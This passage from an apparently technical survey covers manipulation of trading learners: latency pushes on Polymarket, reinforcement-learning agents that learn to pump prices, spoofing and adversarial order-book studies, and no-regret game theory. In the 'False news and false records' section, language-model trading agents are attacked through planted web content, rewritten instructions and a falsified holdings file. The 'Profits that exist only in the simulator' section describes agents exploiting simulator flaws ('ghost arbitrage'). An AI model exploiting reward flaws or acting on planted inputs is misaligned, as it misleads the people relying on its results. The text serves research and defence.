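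Polymarket delayed takers by 250 milliseconds for nearly all of the period in which Dai and colleagues found successful pushes. It shortened the delay three days after the 60-second average began, yet the pushes did not return. A delay gives makers time to withdraw old offers, but a manipulator can buy contracts minutes before the end and then doesn't need to trade on Polymarket again.

A minimum wait between trades would do little more. The XRP scheme needed only a position in the contract and one purchase on Binance, which could be minutes apart. Even a one-minute wait across both markets would have allowed a purchase two minutes before the end.

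Averaging lets everyone trade as fast as before but makes the contract depend on prices that a brief push can't change. However, traders who look only at the current price can lose money. Suppose bitcoin is 0.03% above the starting level for the first 50 seconds of the final minute and 0.03% below it for the last ten. The average is 0.02% above, so "up" wins. A bot that sees the fall and sells "up" contracts cheaply will lose money to anyone who has kept track of the average.

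## Reinforcement learning in simulated markets

Young's program on Polymarket learned to forecast prices, and a fixed rule turned its forecasts into trades. Reinforcement learning trains the trading rule itself. At each step the agent sees a description of its situation, called the state, chooses an action and receives a reward, such as the money it has just made or lost. Nobody tells it which action was right. It tries out actions, some of them at random, and gradually comes to prefer those that lead to more reward. Aldridge, An and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Finance*, give the usual objective as

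$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^{t}R_t\right]$$

R_t is the reward at step t, π is the rule for choosing actions, and γ, usually a little below 1, reduces the weight of later rewards. An agent may lose a lot of money while it is experimenting, so researchers usually train it in a simulated market.

### A market that can be pumped

*Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?* (Tsaknaki, Macrì and Lillo, 2026) tested whether an agent could learn to profit from the price moves that its own orders cause. The simulated market has only one asset, so there is no leading asset for the agent to follow. The agent has the role of the adversary in the earlier examples.

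In step t the agent trades v_t units, which is positive for a purchase and negative for a sale. The market price S_t and the price the agent pays or receives, S̃_t, are

$$S_t=S_{t-1}+\theta\,\mathrm{sign}(v_t)\,|v_t|^{\delta}+\sigma\,\xi_t,\qquad \tilde S_t=S_{t-1}+\kappa\,v_t$$

Here θ is the strength of the order's lasting effect on the price, not a lag. σξ_t is random noise, and κ makes large orders more expensive. If a point is 0.0001 of the currency unit, θ is 1 point and κ is 3 points. The exponent δ is 0.1, so the lasting effect hardly grows with the size of the order. Ten purchases of one unit each raise the price by 10 points, but a single sale of ten units lowers it by only 1.3 points.

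The agent has 21 steps to complete a round trip, which is a dynamic arbitrage if it makes a profit on average. Suppose it buys 0.05 units in each of the first 20 steps and sells the whole unit in the last. Its purchases raise the price, so it gains 7.8 points on average before trading costs of 3.2 points, for a profit of 4.6 points. Trading costs grow with the square of the order size, so the agent would lose money if it bought more than about 0.14 units per step. The most profitable plan with one buying speed and one selling speed is to buy for 18 steps and sell for three, which earns 10.4 points.

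A waiting time would reduce this profit but not eliminate it. If the agent had time for only one purchase and one sale, it could earn at most 0.024 points on average, according to the formulas of Tsaknaki and colleagues. This is 1/210 of the profit from 20 equal purchases and one sale.

### Learning from 500 round trips

Tsaknaki and colleagues trained their agent with deep deterministic policy gradient, a method that uses two neural networks, an actor and a critic. The actor takes the agent's holdings, the step number and the price as inputs and outputs how much to trade. The critic learns to estimate how much reward will follow from a given trade in a given state. Training adjusts the actor towards trades with higher estimated reward, and random noise added to the actor's output makes the agent try new trades. After 500 simulated round trips, the agent had learned to buy for 20 steps and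 sell everything in the last, as the rules required.

Tsaknaki and colleagues compared the agent with a program that had the correct equations but not the values of θ, κ and δ. The program estimated these values from simulated orders executed at a constant speed, then computed the trades that would be most profitable if its estimates were right. One version used 500 orders, matching the number of round trips the agent learned from, and another used 5,000. The researchers tested each strategy on 1,000 new round trips. They repeated the whole procedure 100 times for both versions of the program because the results varied so much.

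| Volatility per step (points) | Learned agent | Model fitted to 500 orders | Model fitted to 5,000 orders | Best two-speed plan, true values known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 (low) | 5 | −1,071 | 13 | 13 |
| 30 (intermediate) | 5 | −2,562 | 1 | 14 |
| 168 (high) | 11 | −5,942 | −4,082 | 32 |

The table gives the average profit per round trip in points. At low and intermediate volatility, the agent made a small but statistically significant profit. With equal amounts of data, it beat the fitted model at every volatility level. Tsaknaki and colleagues' statement that the fitted model wins at low volatility is true only of the version with ten times as much data as the agent.

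The fitted model probably does so badly because an error in κ alone can ruin its plan. At high volatility, the standard error of its estimate of κ from 500 orders was 17 points, when the true value was 3. If the estimate implies that large orders cost almost nothing, the program trades as much as it can and then pays the true cost. The agent avoids this because it never estimates κ and learns directly from the cost of every large order.

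That experience would be expensive in a real market. Trading 5 units in each of 20 steps costs about 1,500 points, as much as the finished strategy earns in 300 round trips.

At high volatility, the agent's 11 points could easily be luck. But the standard deviation of its results grew almost exactly in proportion to the market's volatility, which suggests that it traded in much the same way at all three levels. In this model, the average profit from a given series of trades doesn't depend on volatility, so the agent probably still had an edge of about 5 points. Detecting that edge would have taken some 30,000 test round trips. The high level is also the realistic one, since Tsaknaki and colleagues based it on Microsoft shares. A trader who had to pay for each test would have trouble finding out whether the strategy worked.

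The printed formula for the agent's reward casts some doubt on what the agent learned. It counts the value of purchases as income instead of expense, which may have encouraged the agent to buy, and the rules then forced it to sell. When Tsaknaki and colleagues reversed the sign, the agent sold first and bought back at the end, which is just as profitable because the model treats buying and selling alike. Still, buying is profitable only in small amounts, and the agent settled on roughly 0.05 units per step even though it could trade up to 15.

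The model uses a formula for how the price responds and contains no other traders. Tsaknaki and colleagues cite a 2020 simulation by Mizuta that does include other traders. In that simulation, a program that improved its strategy by trial and selection discovered that it could buy, wait for trend-following agents to push the price higher, and sell to them. In *Spoofing and Manipulating*, Cartea, Chang and García-Arenas (2024) argue that any learning algorithm can learn to manipulate an order book without its designers intending it, because the manipulation lies in the sequence of orders rather than in any single order.

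### False orders

Spoofing is posting orders that one plans to withdraw before anyone accepts them, so that other traders expect the price to move. The United States banned it in 2010. The order book is the leader here, since many traders use its waiting orders to predict the next price. Manipulating the order book costs little because a spoofer whose plan works never has to buy anything.

Wang and Wellman built a simulated market in 2017 to study how spoofing affects traders who learn from the order book. *Spoofing the Limit Order Book* (Wang, Hoang and colleagues, 2021) extended it. Some traders in their market ignore the order book. Others use recent orders to estimate how likely a bid at each price is to succeed, then choose the price with the best combination of profit and likelihood. In a later version, the estimate is the volume of orders that suggest a bid would succeed, divided by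 the sum of that volume and the volume of bids at the same price or higher that have not succeeded.

Suppose 30 units of recent orders suggest that a bid of 99 would succeed, and bids for 10 units at 99 or more remain unfilled. The trader puts the chance of success at 30/40, or 75%. If a spoofer posts bids for 200 units at 99, the estimate falls to 30/240, or 12.5%. The trader concludes it has to bid more, and the spoofer can sell at the higher price.

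Without spoofing, learning from the order book was profitable and made prices more accurate. When spoofing was introduced, fewer traders found this learning worthwhile, but some still did, so spoofers could still manipulate the market and traders as a group gained less. Wang and colleagues tested two kinds of defence. The exchange can hide the few best price levels on each side, so that traders no longer see false orders placed just behind the best price. Spoofers could uncover the hidden prices with test orders, but the risk and effort outweighed the gains. Alternatively, traders can ignore orders at the levels where spoofers usually post, or correct their own bids for the bias that spoofing causes.

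How much a spoofer can achieve also depends on the size of its orders and how liquid the market is. *Learning Not to Spoof* (2023) simulated a market that included ten fast traders who predicted prices from the balance of buy and sell orders, and found that larger false orders harmed these traders more, up to a limit. In *The Effect of Liquidity*, Gu, Wang and colleagues (2024) found that spoofing was much less profitable, and harmed other traders much less, in simulated markets with high liquidity.

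### Spoofing in batch auctions

*The Spoofing Resistance of Frequent Call Markets* (Liu, Polukarov and colleagues, 2022) compares spoofing under continuous trading with spoofing in batch auctions held every ten steps. Ordinary traders arrived at random and each posted an order for one unit. A single spoofer kept bids for 200 units one price step below the best bid, moved them whenever that bid changed, and planned to sell at the end. The next table shows the average gain per trader in markets with 200 traders, in the simulation's own units.

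| Market | Ordinary traders, no spoofing | Ordinary traders, with spoofing | Spoofer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous, volatile asset | 6,420 | 6,049 | 6,664 |
| Continuous, stable asset | 4,948 | 4,709 | 4,749 |
| Batches, volatile asset | 6,417 | 6,739 | −20,796 |
| Batches, stable asset | 5,345 | 5,517 | −23,405 |

In continuous markets, spoofing cost the other traders about 5% of their gains. In batch markets, the spoofer lost heavily and the other traders did better than before. When traders could choose their strategy, they spoofed 18–29% of the time in continuous markets and never in batch markets.

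A likely reason is that the false bids became real purchases. About 20 traders arrive during each ten-step interval. If enough of them want to sell, they use up the better bids and reach the spoofer's large order, and the spoofer buys units it never wanted. Under continuous trading, the spoofer can usually move its order after each trade. A spoofer designed for batch auctions might post smaller orders and lose less. Spoofing still hurt the market as a whole under batch auctions. With a volatile asset, it reduced the share of possible gains from trade that traders realized from 77% to 60%.

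This experiment comes closest to testing how waiting affects exploitation, but it compares only two settings and applies the interval to all traders, including the spoofer. No experiment seems to vary the minimal waiting time of a learned trader and measure how much an adversary can take from it. Such a test would have to train a new adversary for each waiting time, since the best attack on an agent that trades every second may work poorly against one that trades once a minute.

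### Small changes to market data

Spoofers design their false orders by hand, but an attacker can also compute them from the victim's forecasting model by looking for the smallest change in the data that makes the forecast wrong. *Adversarial Attacks on Machine Learning Systems for High-Frequency Trading* (Goldblum, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2020) did this with recorded Nasdaq orders for three companies, including Ford. The models used one minute of order-book data to predict whether a price would rise, fall or stay about the same over the next ten seconds. The best were right about 37% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing.

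The attacker could only add orders at the ten best prices on each side. For one neural network trained on Ford data, orders worth an average of 24,055 dollars, or 0.4% of the shares on offer, cut accuracy from 36.6% to 7.2%. Random orders worth over 2 million dollars lowered accuracy by only 3.4 percentage points. Attacks on Nvidia had much less effect because its shares cost about 180 dollars each, which meant the attacker could change the data only in coarse steps.

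In this first test, the attacker saw the whole minute before placing its orders and knew the details of the model. Goldblum and colleagues then removed both advantages. They prepared one fixed sequence of orders in advance and used it on data it had not been designed for. To suggest a falling price, the sequence placed orders to sell, then buy, then sell again. It changed 36% of the network's correct forecasts to the forecast the attacker wanted. Against a different type of network, which the attacker had not studied, it succeeded 40% of the time.

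These figures measure wrong forecasts, not lost money. The test also replayed recorded data, so other traders could not react to the added orders. Other early work had similar results. Miot (2021) found in *Adversarial trading* that such attacks harmed some participants in a simulated order book. *Taking Over the Stock Market* (2020) describes changes to a live data stream that fooled three trading algorithms, even when the attacker did not know how they worked.

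One defence is to train the agent against an adversary. In *Robust Market Making* (2025), a second learning agent sets the market conditions and receives the opposite of the market maker's reward, so it learns to create the conditions that hurt the market maker most. In response, the market maker can offer to buy, to sell, both, or neither.

### False news and false records

Since 2025, researchers have turned to trading agents built on large language models, which read news and social media as well as prices. For these agents, the leading signal in a lagged correlation can be a social media post, which anyone can write.

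*Poisoning Agentic Alpha* (2026) examines systems in which several such agents divide the work among analysts, researchers, a trader and a risk manager. One type of attacker only plants false content on websites that the analysts read. Another has access to the system and rewrites one agent's instructions. The study compares four ways of organizing the agents and tracks whether the false signal reaches the final decision. *Contagion on the Trading Floor* (2026) studies manipulated market sentiment in a similar system and warns that one misled analyst can affect every later step. It proposes an attacker that would learn by reinforcement, rewarded partly for the victims' lost profit, but leaves testing it to future work.

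*TradeTrap* (2025) attacks an agent's memory instead. After some trading sessions, the attacker adds trades that never happened to the file where the agent records its holdings. The agent then bases its next decisions on a false position, and its results drift away from those of an identical agent with a correct file. Checking the leader's price a second time would not help, because the error is in the agent's record of its own holdings.

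### Learning to act late

A reaction delay can also turn a learned trader's profit into a loss. In *Time your hedge with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Benhamou, Saltiel and colleagues (2020) trained agents to protect an investment in a world share index. Each day an agent divided money among four hedging strategies, most of which tend to gain when shares fall. They first trained on data from 2000 to 2006 and tested on 2007, then added 2007 to the training data and tested on 2008, and so on until June 2020.

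Asset managers usually need a day to change their positions, so in half of the tests the agent's decisions took effect one day late. The best agent returned 193.8% without the delay and 81.8% with it. That agent received contextual data, such as investors' appetite for risk and the recent correlation between shares and bonds. Agents given only past returns and volatility did worse.

| What the agent saw | Return without delay | Return with a one-day delay |
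|---|---|---|
| Prices and context (four agents) | 29.3% to 193.8% | 26.3% to 81.8% |
| Prices only (four agents) | 8.6% to 16.9% | −47.7% to −16.7% |

All four price-only agents went from a gain to a loss. Yesterday's price changes may help little tomorrow, while measures of risk appetite change slowly and stay informative for longer. Similarly, the lag-following agent stopped making a profit once its delay was as long as the lag. But each figure comes from a single run over one historical period, so the exact sizes mean little.

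An agent with a delay also has to keep track of orders that have not yet arrived. Suppose that orders in the market of Tsaknaki and colleagues took three steps to arrive. The agent would see its current holdings, but not the three purchases it had already sent. The same observed holdings could then lead to quite different results, depending on what it had ordered. It might keep buying because its holdings still looked small, and end up with far more than it wanted.

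The usual solution is to add the pending actions to the state. If x_t is what the agent would normally see and the delay is d steps, the new state is

$$\tilde x_t=(x_t,\;a_{t-d},\;a_{t-d+1},\;\dots,\;a_{t-1})$$

where a_s is the action it sent at step s. After each step, the oldest pending action takes effect and the newest joins the end of the list. If x_t was a complete description of the market without the delay, the longer state is a complete description with it, so ordinary training methods work again. The same method covers late observations, if the agent combines its last observation with everything it has done since, and it applies equally to an agent that plays a video game with a delay.

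Including pending actions in the state makes the number of possible states grow quickly. With three possible actions and a delay of ten steps, the agent has to distinguish 59,049 lists of pending actions for every market situation. The longer state keeps the agent from buying twice, but it cannot make up for outdated information.

### Profits that exist only in the simulator

An agent trained in a simulator learns to exploit whatever is profitable there, including the simulator's mistakes. In *Law-Strength Frontiers and a No-Free-Lunch Result for Law-Seeking Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang (2025) calls profits from these mistakes ghost arbitrage and studies them with options, contracts that give the right to trade an asset at a set price.

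Option prices must obey certain rules to prevent arbitrage. For example, a two-year option cannot cost less than an otherwise identical one-year option. Zhang generated artificial prices that always obeyed the rules, then trained a neural network to predict the next day's prices from the previous ones. The network's predictions were close, but sometimes broke the rules slightly. If it priced the one-year option at 10.00 and the two-year option at 9.90, an agent trained on its predictions could learn to sell the first and buy the second, and the simulator would credit the agent with a profit that was never available in the original market.

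Zhang measures this profit by finding the nearest set of prices that obeys the rules and calculating what the agent would have earned at those prices. The rest of the agent's reward is ghost arbitrage. Zhang proves that, under certain assumptions, an agent trained only for profit has an incentive to increase its ghost arbitrage once simple strategies earn nearly all the genuine profit.

The experiment supports this less clearly than the proof does. Under normal conditions, every learned agent lost money on average even inside the faulty simulator, while a strategy that never traded gained 0.0191 per step from its starting position. Zhang's tables don't report the ghost profit, and each result comes from a single training run. In one test, adding a moderate penalty for rule-breaking prices to the agent's reward roughly halved the average violation but increased the loss per step from 0.0022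 to 0.0175. Zhang recommends correcting the simulator's prices before the agent sees them, so that it has no false prices to exploit.

A simulator can also model order delays incorrectly. Suppose the lag-following agent trains in a simulator that fills its orders instantly, when real orders take half a second. With a one-second lag and costs of 0.3 cents per trade, the agent makes an average profit of 0.179 cents per trade in the simulator. In the real market, it would lose an average of 0.06 cents per trade, because half of the move it predicts is over before its order arrives.

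The money pump that Tsaknaki and colleagues' agent learned could also exist only in the simulator. It works because, in their model, large orders have almost the same permanent effect on the price as small ones. Studies they cite found that a trade's immediate effect grows more slowly than its size, but they assume this of the permanent effect, with a particularly low exponent. If the permanent effect in the real market were proportional to size and the two coefficients stayed the same, every round trip there would lose money on average, including those the agent learned in the simulator.

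## Repeated games: exploiting a learner that adapts slowly

A lag can also come from the way an agent learns. A learner that chooses whatever has worked best on average so far responds to a change in its surroundings only once the new results outweigh the old ones. An opponent who knows this can make an action give good results for a while, then make it give bad ones while its average is still high. The learners in this section keep learning while an opponent plays against them, whereas Tsaknaki and colleagues finished training their trading agent before they tested it.

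### Regret and mean-based learning

In a repeated game, the same players choose actions over T rounds, and the payoffs in each round depend on everyone's choices. A learner's regret is the difference between what the best single action would have earned over all the rounds and what the learner did earn:

$$\text{regret}=\max_{a}\sum_{t=1}^{T}u_t(a)-\sum_{t=1}^{T}u_t(a_t)$$

u_t(a) is the payoff of action a in round t, given what the other players did, and a_t is the action the learner chose. A no-regret learner is one whose regret per round shrinks to zero as T grows, whatever the others do. Its total regret may keep growing, but more slowly than T.

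A learner that always chooses the action with the best total payoff so far can have high regret. *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms* (Hartline, 2026) describes an opponent who pays 1 for whichever of two actions the learner is not about to choose. The learner earns nothing, while either action alone would have earned about 0.5 per round. The same can happen to any learner whose next choice is predictable, so a no-regret learner has to choose partly at random. A standard method, exponential weights, gives each action a probability that grows exponentially with its total payoff so far. With k actions and payoffs between 0 and 1, this method can keep expected regret over T rounds below 2√(T ln k). For three actions and 10,000 rounds, that is about 210, or 0.021 per round.

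Exponential weights is also mean-based, meaning that it rarely chooses an action whose record is clearly worse than another's. *Selling to a No-Regret Buyer* (Braverman, Mao and colleagues, 2017) defines a learner as mean-based if it chooses an action with probability at most γ whenever that action's total payoff so far is more than γT below another's. Here γ shrinks to zero as T grows. Many common learning methods fit this definition.

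### Selling to a no-regret buyer

Braverman and colleagues asked how much a seller can earn from such a learner. In their example, the seller offers one item per round. The item's value to the buyer varies randomly between rounds. It is 25 cents in half of the rounds, 50 cents in a quarter and 1 dollar in a quarter. The buyer keeps a separate record of results for each value. With a fixed price, the seller can earn at most 25 cents per round on average, or 300 dollars over 1,200 rounds.

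Now suppose the buyer can either bid 1 dollar or stay out. For the first 600 rounds, the seller gives the item away whenever the buyer bids. For the last 600, the seller charges the full dollar.

When the item is worth 1 dollar to the buyer, bidding never loses money, so the buyer always bids. At a value of 50 cents, the buyer gains 50 cents in each free round and loses 50 cents in each paid one. The record of bidding stays positive until the end, so the buyer keeps bidding. At a value of 25 cents, the buyer gains 25 cents in each free round and loses 75 cents in each paid one, so the record reaches zero after 200 paid rounds and the buyer stops. The seller therefore earns 1 dollar in each of rounds 601 to 800 and in half of the remaining 400 rounds, for a total of 400 dollars, which is a third more than the best fixed price brings.

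The buyer has no regret by the definition above. At values of 25 and 50 cents it breaks even, as it would have if it had never bid. The seller takes back through overpayments only what the buyer gained from the free items, so this is not a strict money pump, which would leave the buyer poorer than at the start.

The seller can earn even more with a larger menu of bids. Braverman and colleagues prove that a seller can extract almost the full value of the items (600 dollars here) from any mean-based buyer, without knowing how often each value occurs. *Selling to Multiple No-Regret Buyers* (Cai, Weinberg and colleagues, 2023) extends this result to auctions with several buyers.

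These schemes need a buyer who will consider bidding more than the item is worth, but a buyer who never does so can still lose out. Suppose the buyer can bid 25 or 50 cents and pays its bid if it wins. The seller rejects bids of 25 cents for the first 400 rounds and accepts them after that. When the item is worth 1 dollar, the buyer keeps bidding 50 cents, because until the last round that bid has the higher total payoff, counted from the first round. The buyer therefore takes 800 rounds to respond to the halved price, and the seller earns 350 dollars.

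Braverman and colleagues argue that continuing to overpay is not foolish, because the buyer can't tell whether the recent prices are the new norm or an anomaly. They also designed a no-regret buyer that resists the scheme by comparing its results with what it would have earned by acting as if its value were lower. In the first example, a buyer with a value of 50 cents would see that the policy of a 25-cent buyer, who stops at round 800, was doing better, and would stop too. Against this buyer, the seller's average advantage per round over the best fixed price shrinks to zero.

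### What an opponent can secure, and when it can get more

In *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019) extended the question from sales to any two-player game with a finite number of actions. They call the learner's opponent the optimizer. Their benchmark is the Stackelberg value, the most the optimizer could earn per round by announcing a strategy (possibly a random mix of actions) and letting the learner choose its best reply.

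The optimizer can earn almost this much against any no-regret learner by playing that strategy in every round, adjusted slightly so that the desired reply is strictly the best one. The learner then has to settle on that reply, or its regret would keep growing in proportion to T. The proof assumes that the learner has no action it could always replace without loss.

The optimizer cannot do better than the Stackelberg value if the two players' payoffs always sum to the same amount, or if the learner has only two actions. If the learner has three actions, the optimizer sometimes can. In the following game, adapted from Deng and colleagues, each cell gives the optimizer's payoff and then the learner's.

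| | Learner plays Left | Learner plays Middle | Learner plays Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimizer plays Top | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Optimizer plays Bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The optimizer would like to play Bottom while the learner plays Right. But if the optimizer announces that it will play Bottom more than half the time, the learner's best reply is Middle, which gives the optimizer a payoff of −2. If the optimizer plays Bottom half the time or less, it cannot average more than zero. The Stackelberg value is therefore zero.

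Suppose instead that the optimizer plays Top for 500 rounds and then Bottom for 500, against a learner that follows the best total so far. After the first half, the totals are 50 for Left, −500 for Middle and 0 for Right, so the learner is playing Left. Fifty rounds later, Left has fallen to zero and the learner switches to Right. Middle would now earn 1 per round, but its total is −450, and it does not catch up until round 1,000. The optimizer collects 2 in each of about 450 rounds, an average of 0.9 per round. The learner finishes at about zero. No single action would have done better, so it has no regret. (A real mean-based learner changes over more gradually, which makes little difference in a long game.)

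Finding the most profitable plan is much harder than finding a profitable one. *Computational Intractability of Strategizing against Online Learners* (2025) proves that, unless P = NP, no efficient program can compute a nearly optimal strategy against exponential weights in every game. In this example, however, the optimizer only had to change its action once to make a profit.

### Swap regret

Ordinary regret compares the learner with a single fixed action. Swap regret compares it with every rule of the form "whenever you played this, play that instead":

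$$\text{swap regret}=\max_{\phi}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left[u_t(\phi(a_t))-u_t(a_t)\right]$$

φ is a rule that assigns a replacement to each action, or leaves it unchanged. In the last example, replacing Right with Middle would have gained 1 in each of 450 rounds, so the learner's swap regret is 450 although its ordinary regret is zero.

Blum and Mansour found a way to turn any no-regret learner into one with no swap regret, meaning that its swap regret per round shrinks to zero. Hartline explains how this changes the example. The new learner keeps a separate record of the rounds in which it played each action. When it switches to Right, it starts a new record that leaves out the 500 rounds of Top, so Middle quickly takes the lead. Once the learner moves to Middle, the optimizer starts losing 2 per round.

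Deng and colleagues prove that no optimizer can average more than the Stackelberg value in the long run against a learner with low swap regret. Suppose we group the rounds by what the learner played. In the rounds when it played Right, the optimizer's actions add up to some mix of Top and Bottom. If another reply to that mix were clearly better than Right, the learner would have gained a lot by switching to it in those rounds, so its swap regret would be large. The learner is therefore close to its best reply in every group large enough to affect the average, and the optimizer earns at most about what it could have earned by announcing that group's mix. *Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games* (2022) shows that low swap regret is also necessary, by constructing, for any learner without it, a game in which an optimizer can exploit that learner.

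The limit can take many rounds to restrict the optimizer. Hartline bounds the optimizer's excess profit per round by the learner's swap regret per round times a constant C, which depends on the game and can be enormous. Suppose that when the optimizer plays Up, the optimizer earns 1 dollar if the learner plays Left, and the learner earns 1 cent if it plays Right. All other payoffs are zero. The Stackelberg value is zero, because a learner who expects Up will choose Right. But if the learner always plays Left while the optimizer plays Up half of the time, the learner loses only half a cent per round on average and the optimizer gains 50 cents.

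### More complex games and several learners

Low swap regret is not enough to prevent manipulation in games where players have private information or take turns within a round. *Swap Regret and Correlated Equilibria Beyond Normal-Form Games* (2025) defines a stronger measure, profile swap regret, and proves that in a broad class of games a learner is non-manipulable exactly when its profile swap regret is low. It also gives an efficient learner whose profile swap regret grows only in proportion to √T. *Swap Regret Minimization Through Response-Based Approachability* (2026) simplifies the computation considerably.

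Learners that are each safe from manipulation on their own may be exploitable as a group. *Non-manipulability and Approachability Beyond Two-Player Games* (Collina, Fullerton and colleagues, 2026) considers a marketplace where sellers use programs to set prices and the marketplace's owner wants to profit from them. Even if every program has no swap regret, the owner may gain by varying its behaviour over time. One difficulty is that the programs' actions can become correlated without communication, for example when two programs both play one action in even rounds and another in odd rounds.

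Collina and colleagues designed a set of learners that remove the owner's advantage if all the sellers use them. In every round, the learners must compute a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies where no player gains by changing only their own. This can take impractically long, and Collina and colleagues prove that, under a standard assumption about computational difficulty, no fast alternative exists for games in general.

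However, facing several learners is not always an advantage. *Playing against no-regret players* (2022) gives a game in which an optimizer facing two no-regret learners earns less than its Stackelberg value.

### Average losses and total losses

A no-regret learner that can always decline to trade, for a payoff of zero, cannot lose a fixed amount per round forever. If it lost a cent every round, always declining would have earned it a cent more per round, so its average regret would not shrink to zero.

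That is weaker than never losing. The learner may lose heavily for a while, as the buyer with a value of 25 cents did for 200 rounds. Its total loss can also grow without limit. For exponential weights with three actions, the bound on total regret rises from 210 after 10,000 rounds to about 2,100 after a million, even though the average per round falls by a factor of ten.

These guarantees don't require anyone to act more slowly. The learner may change its action in every round, because the way it keeps its records protects it. A minimum wait between price changes would not have stopped the seller, who changed the price once in 1,200 rounds.

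### When results arrive late

Suppose the buyer in the first sales example learns the result of each round 50 rounds late. When its value is 25 cents, it overpays for 250 rounds instead of 200. If it bid from the start, it ends up about 19 dollars poorer instead of breaking even, and the seller's revenue rises from 400 to 425 dollars.

In the game with Top and Bottom, the same delay postpones both of the learner's switches by 50 rounds, so the learner starts playing Right later but plays it for the same number of rounds. The optimizer gains nothing from the delay and has to wait longer for its profit. A mean-based learner already takes hundreds of rounds to respond in these examples, and its response time grows with the length of the game, so a fixed delay matters less in longer games.

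Delay can do more damage to a learner that would otherwise adapt quickly. Joulani, György and Szepesvári (2013), in *Online Learning under Delayed Feedback*, build on a method from 2002 that handles a delay of d rounds by running d + 1 copies of a learner in turn. By the time a copy's next turn comes, the result of its last one has arrived, so no copy experiences any delay. But each copy learns from only a fraction of the rounds. If f(T) is the bound on the original learner's regret, the bound for all the copies together is

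$$(d+1)\,f\!\left(\frac{T}{d+1}\right)$$

When f grows in proportion to √T, the bound increases by a factor of √(d + 1). A delay of 99 rounds makes the bound ten times as large, so the learner needs 100 times as many rounds to reach the same average regret. The argument also works for swap regret, because no single replacement rule can gain more than the best rules chosen separately for each copy. A delay therefore loosens the limit that Hartline's inequality places on what an optimizer can take.

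A better learning algorithm can't avoid this loss in the worst case. An opponent can play in blocks of d + 1 rounds and change its behaviour only between blocks, so the learner gets its first result from each block just as that block ends. If the payoffs instead vary at random around fixed averages, old results stay informative, and Joulani and colleagues find that delay only adds to the regret, rather than multiplying it as it does against such an opponent.

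*Optimal Learning in Games with Arbitrary Delays* (Esposito, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2026) gives a learner for delays that vary unpredictably. The learner's regret against any opponent grows no faster than √(T + D), where T is the number of rounds and D is the sum of all the delays, which is the best possible rate. If both players in a zero-sum game use this learner, and the payoffs change smoothly with their actions, each player's regret stays below a limit that depends on how many results are missing at once, not on T.

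Without such precautions, even a delay of one round can disrupt learning. Fujimoto, Abe and Ariu (2025), in *Learning from Delayed Feedback in Games via Extra Prediction*, studied matching pennies, in which one player wins if two coins match and the other if they differ. Each learner uses the latest payoffs as its prediction of the next ones. Two such learners spiral in towards the equilibrium when there is no delay, but a delay of one round makes them spiral away from it. Giving the latest result more weight corrects this, because the learner then extrapolates the recent trend. For a delay of m rounds, Fujimoto and colleagues prove that adding the latest result m + 1 extra times is enough.

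### Delaying a learner to protect it

Delay can protect a learner from an impatient opponent. *Learning in Stackelberg Games with Non-myopic Agents* (Haghtalab, Lykouris and colleagues, 2022) considers a learner that moves first in each round and tries to infer the other player's preferences from the replies. For example, a seller might test prices on a buyer. A buyer willing to pay 5 dollars may refuse that price so that the seller underestimates what they would pay and charges less in future.

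Suppose the seller uses each reply only after D rounds, and the buyer values a payoff one round later at a fraction γ of the same payoff now. If payoffs lie between 0 and 1, everything the buyer could gain from misleading the seller is worth at most

$$\varepsilon=\gamma^{D}+\gamma^{D+1}+\dots=\frac{\gamma^{D}}{1-\gamma}$$

today. The buyer will therefore never give up more than ε in the current round to mislead the seller. With γ = 0.9, a delay of 66 rounds brings ε below 0.01. The seller can then treat the replies as almost honest, using a learning method that tolerates small errors.

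This protection slows the seller's learning. Running D copies in turn could multiply its regret by D, though for several kinds of game Haghtalab and colleagues found methods where the delay adds to the regret instead of multiplying it. More patient opponents also require longer delays. With γ = 0.999, the seller needs a delay of about 11,500 rounds to reach the same ε. The optimizers of Deng and colleagues value all rounds equally, so the formula gives no protection against them at any delay.

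This resembles the case of the agent that checked the leader's price a second time before buying. There, too, the delay worked because the manipulator had to take a loss before collecting the gain. The seller who gives items away for 600 rounds accepts such a loss and still profits.

### Prices that no efficient trader can exploit

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) sets a different standard, which limits an exploiter's total profit instead of the average. The reasoner in the paper assigns probabilities to mathematical statements, such as "the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7", and revises them daily. Each probability is also the price, in dollars, at which anyone may buy or sell a share that pays 1 dollar if the statement is true.

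A trader in this setting is a program that reads the prices up to the current day and places orders. It is efficiently computable if its running time on day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n. The logical induction criterion requires that no efficiently computable trader can make unlimited profits over time while keeping its possible losses limited.

The usual ban on Dutch books would be too strict here, because a bookmaker who has proved a theorem can win a sure profit from anyone who still doubts it. Only a reasoner that already knew every theorem would be safe. Under the logical induction criterion, a trader may profit from a theorem that the reasoner has yet to learn, but no trader can have an efficient method for finding such opportunities forever. If some prices kept following others a day later, and an efficient trader could turn this into unlimited profit at limited risk,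 the reasoner would violate the criterion. A reasoner that satisfies it must therefore eventually correct the lag, and doesn't need to make traders wait to do so.

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a program can meet this standard. Each day it combines the strategies of more and more traders into one, and searches for prices at which this combined trader would neither buy nor sell. Such prices may not exist unless orders change continuously with the price. For example, if a statement is true exactly when its own price is below 50 cents, a trader could buy at any price below 50 cents and sell at any other, so it would trade at every price. If its orders instead change gradually from buying to selling, they must be zero at some price.

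The criterion is stronger than no regret in one way, since a no-regret learner's total losses may keep growing. But the criterion sets no common limit on what traders can earn and no deadline by which the reasoner must learn a given pattern, so a trader could profit for a very long time before prices adjusted. A trader with more computing time than the criterion allows might profit forever. Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm impractical because it uses computing resources inefficiently and the known bounds on how fast it learns are poor.

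## AI agents in games and online marketplaces

A program that plays a video game can read the game's state directly and respond within milliseconds, while a person needs about a quarter of a second to react. Developers who want to compare their strategies therefore slow the program down. Two learned agents from 2019, OpenAI Five and AlphaStar, played with such delays and still beat nearly everyone.

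### A fifth of a second in Dota 2

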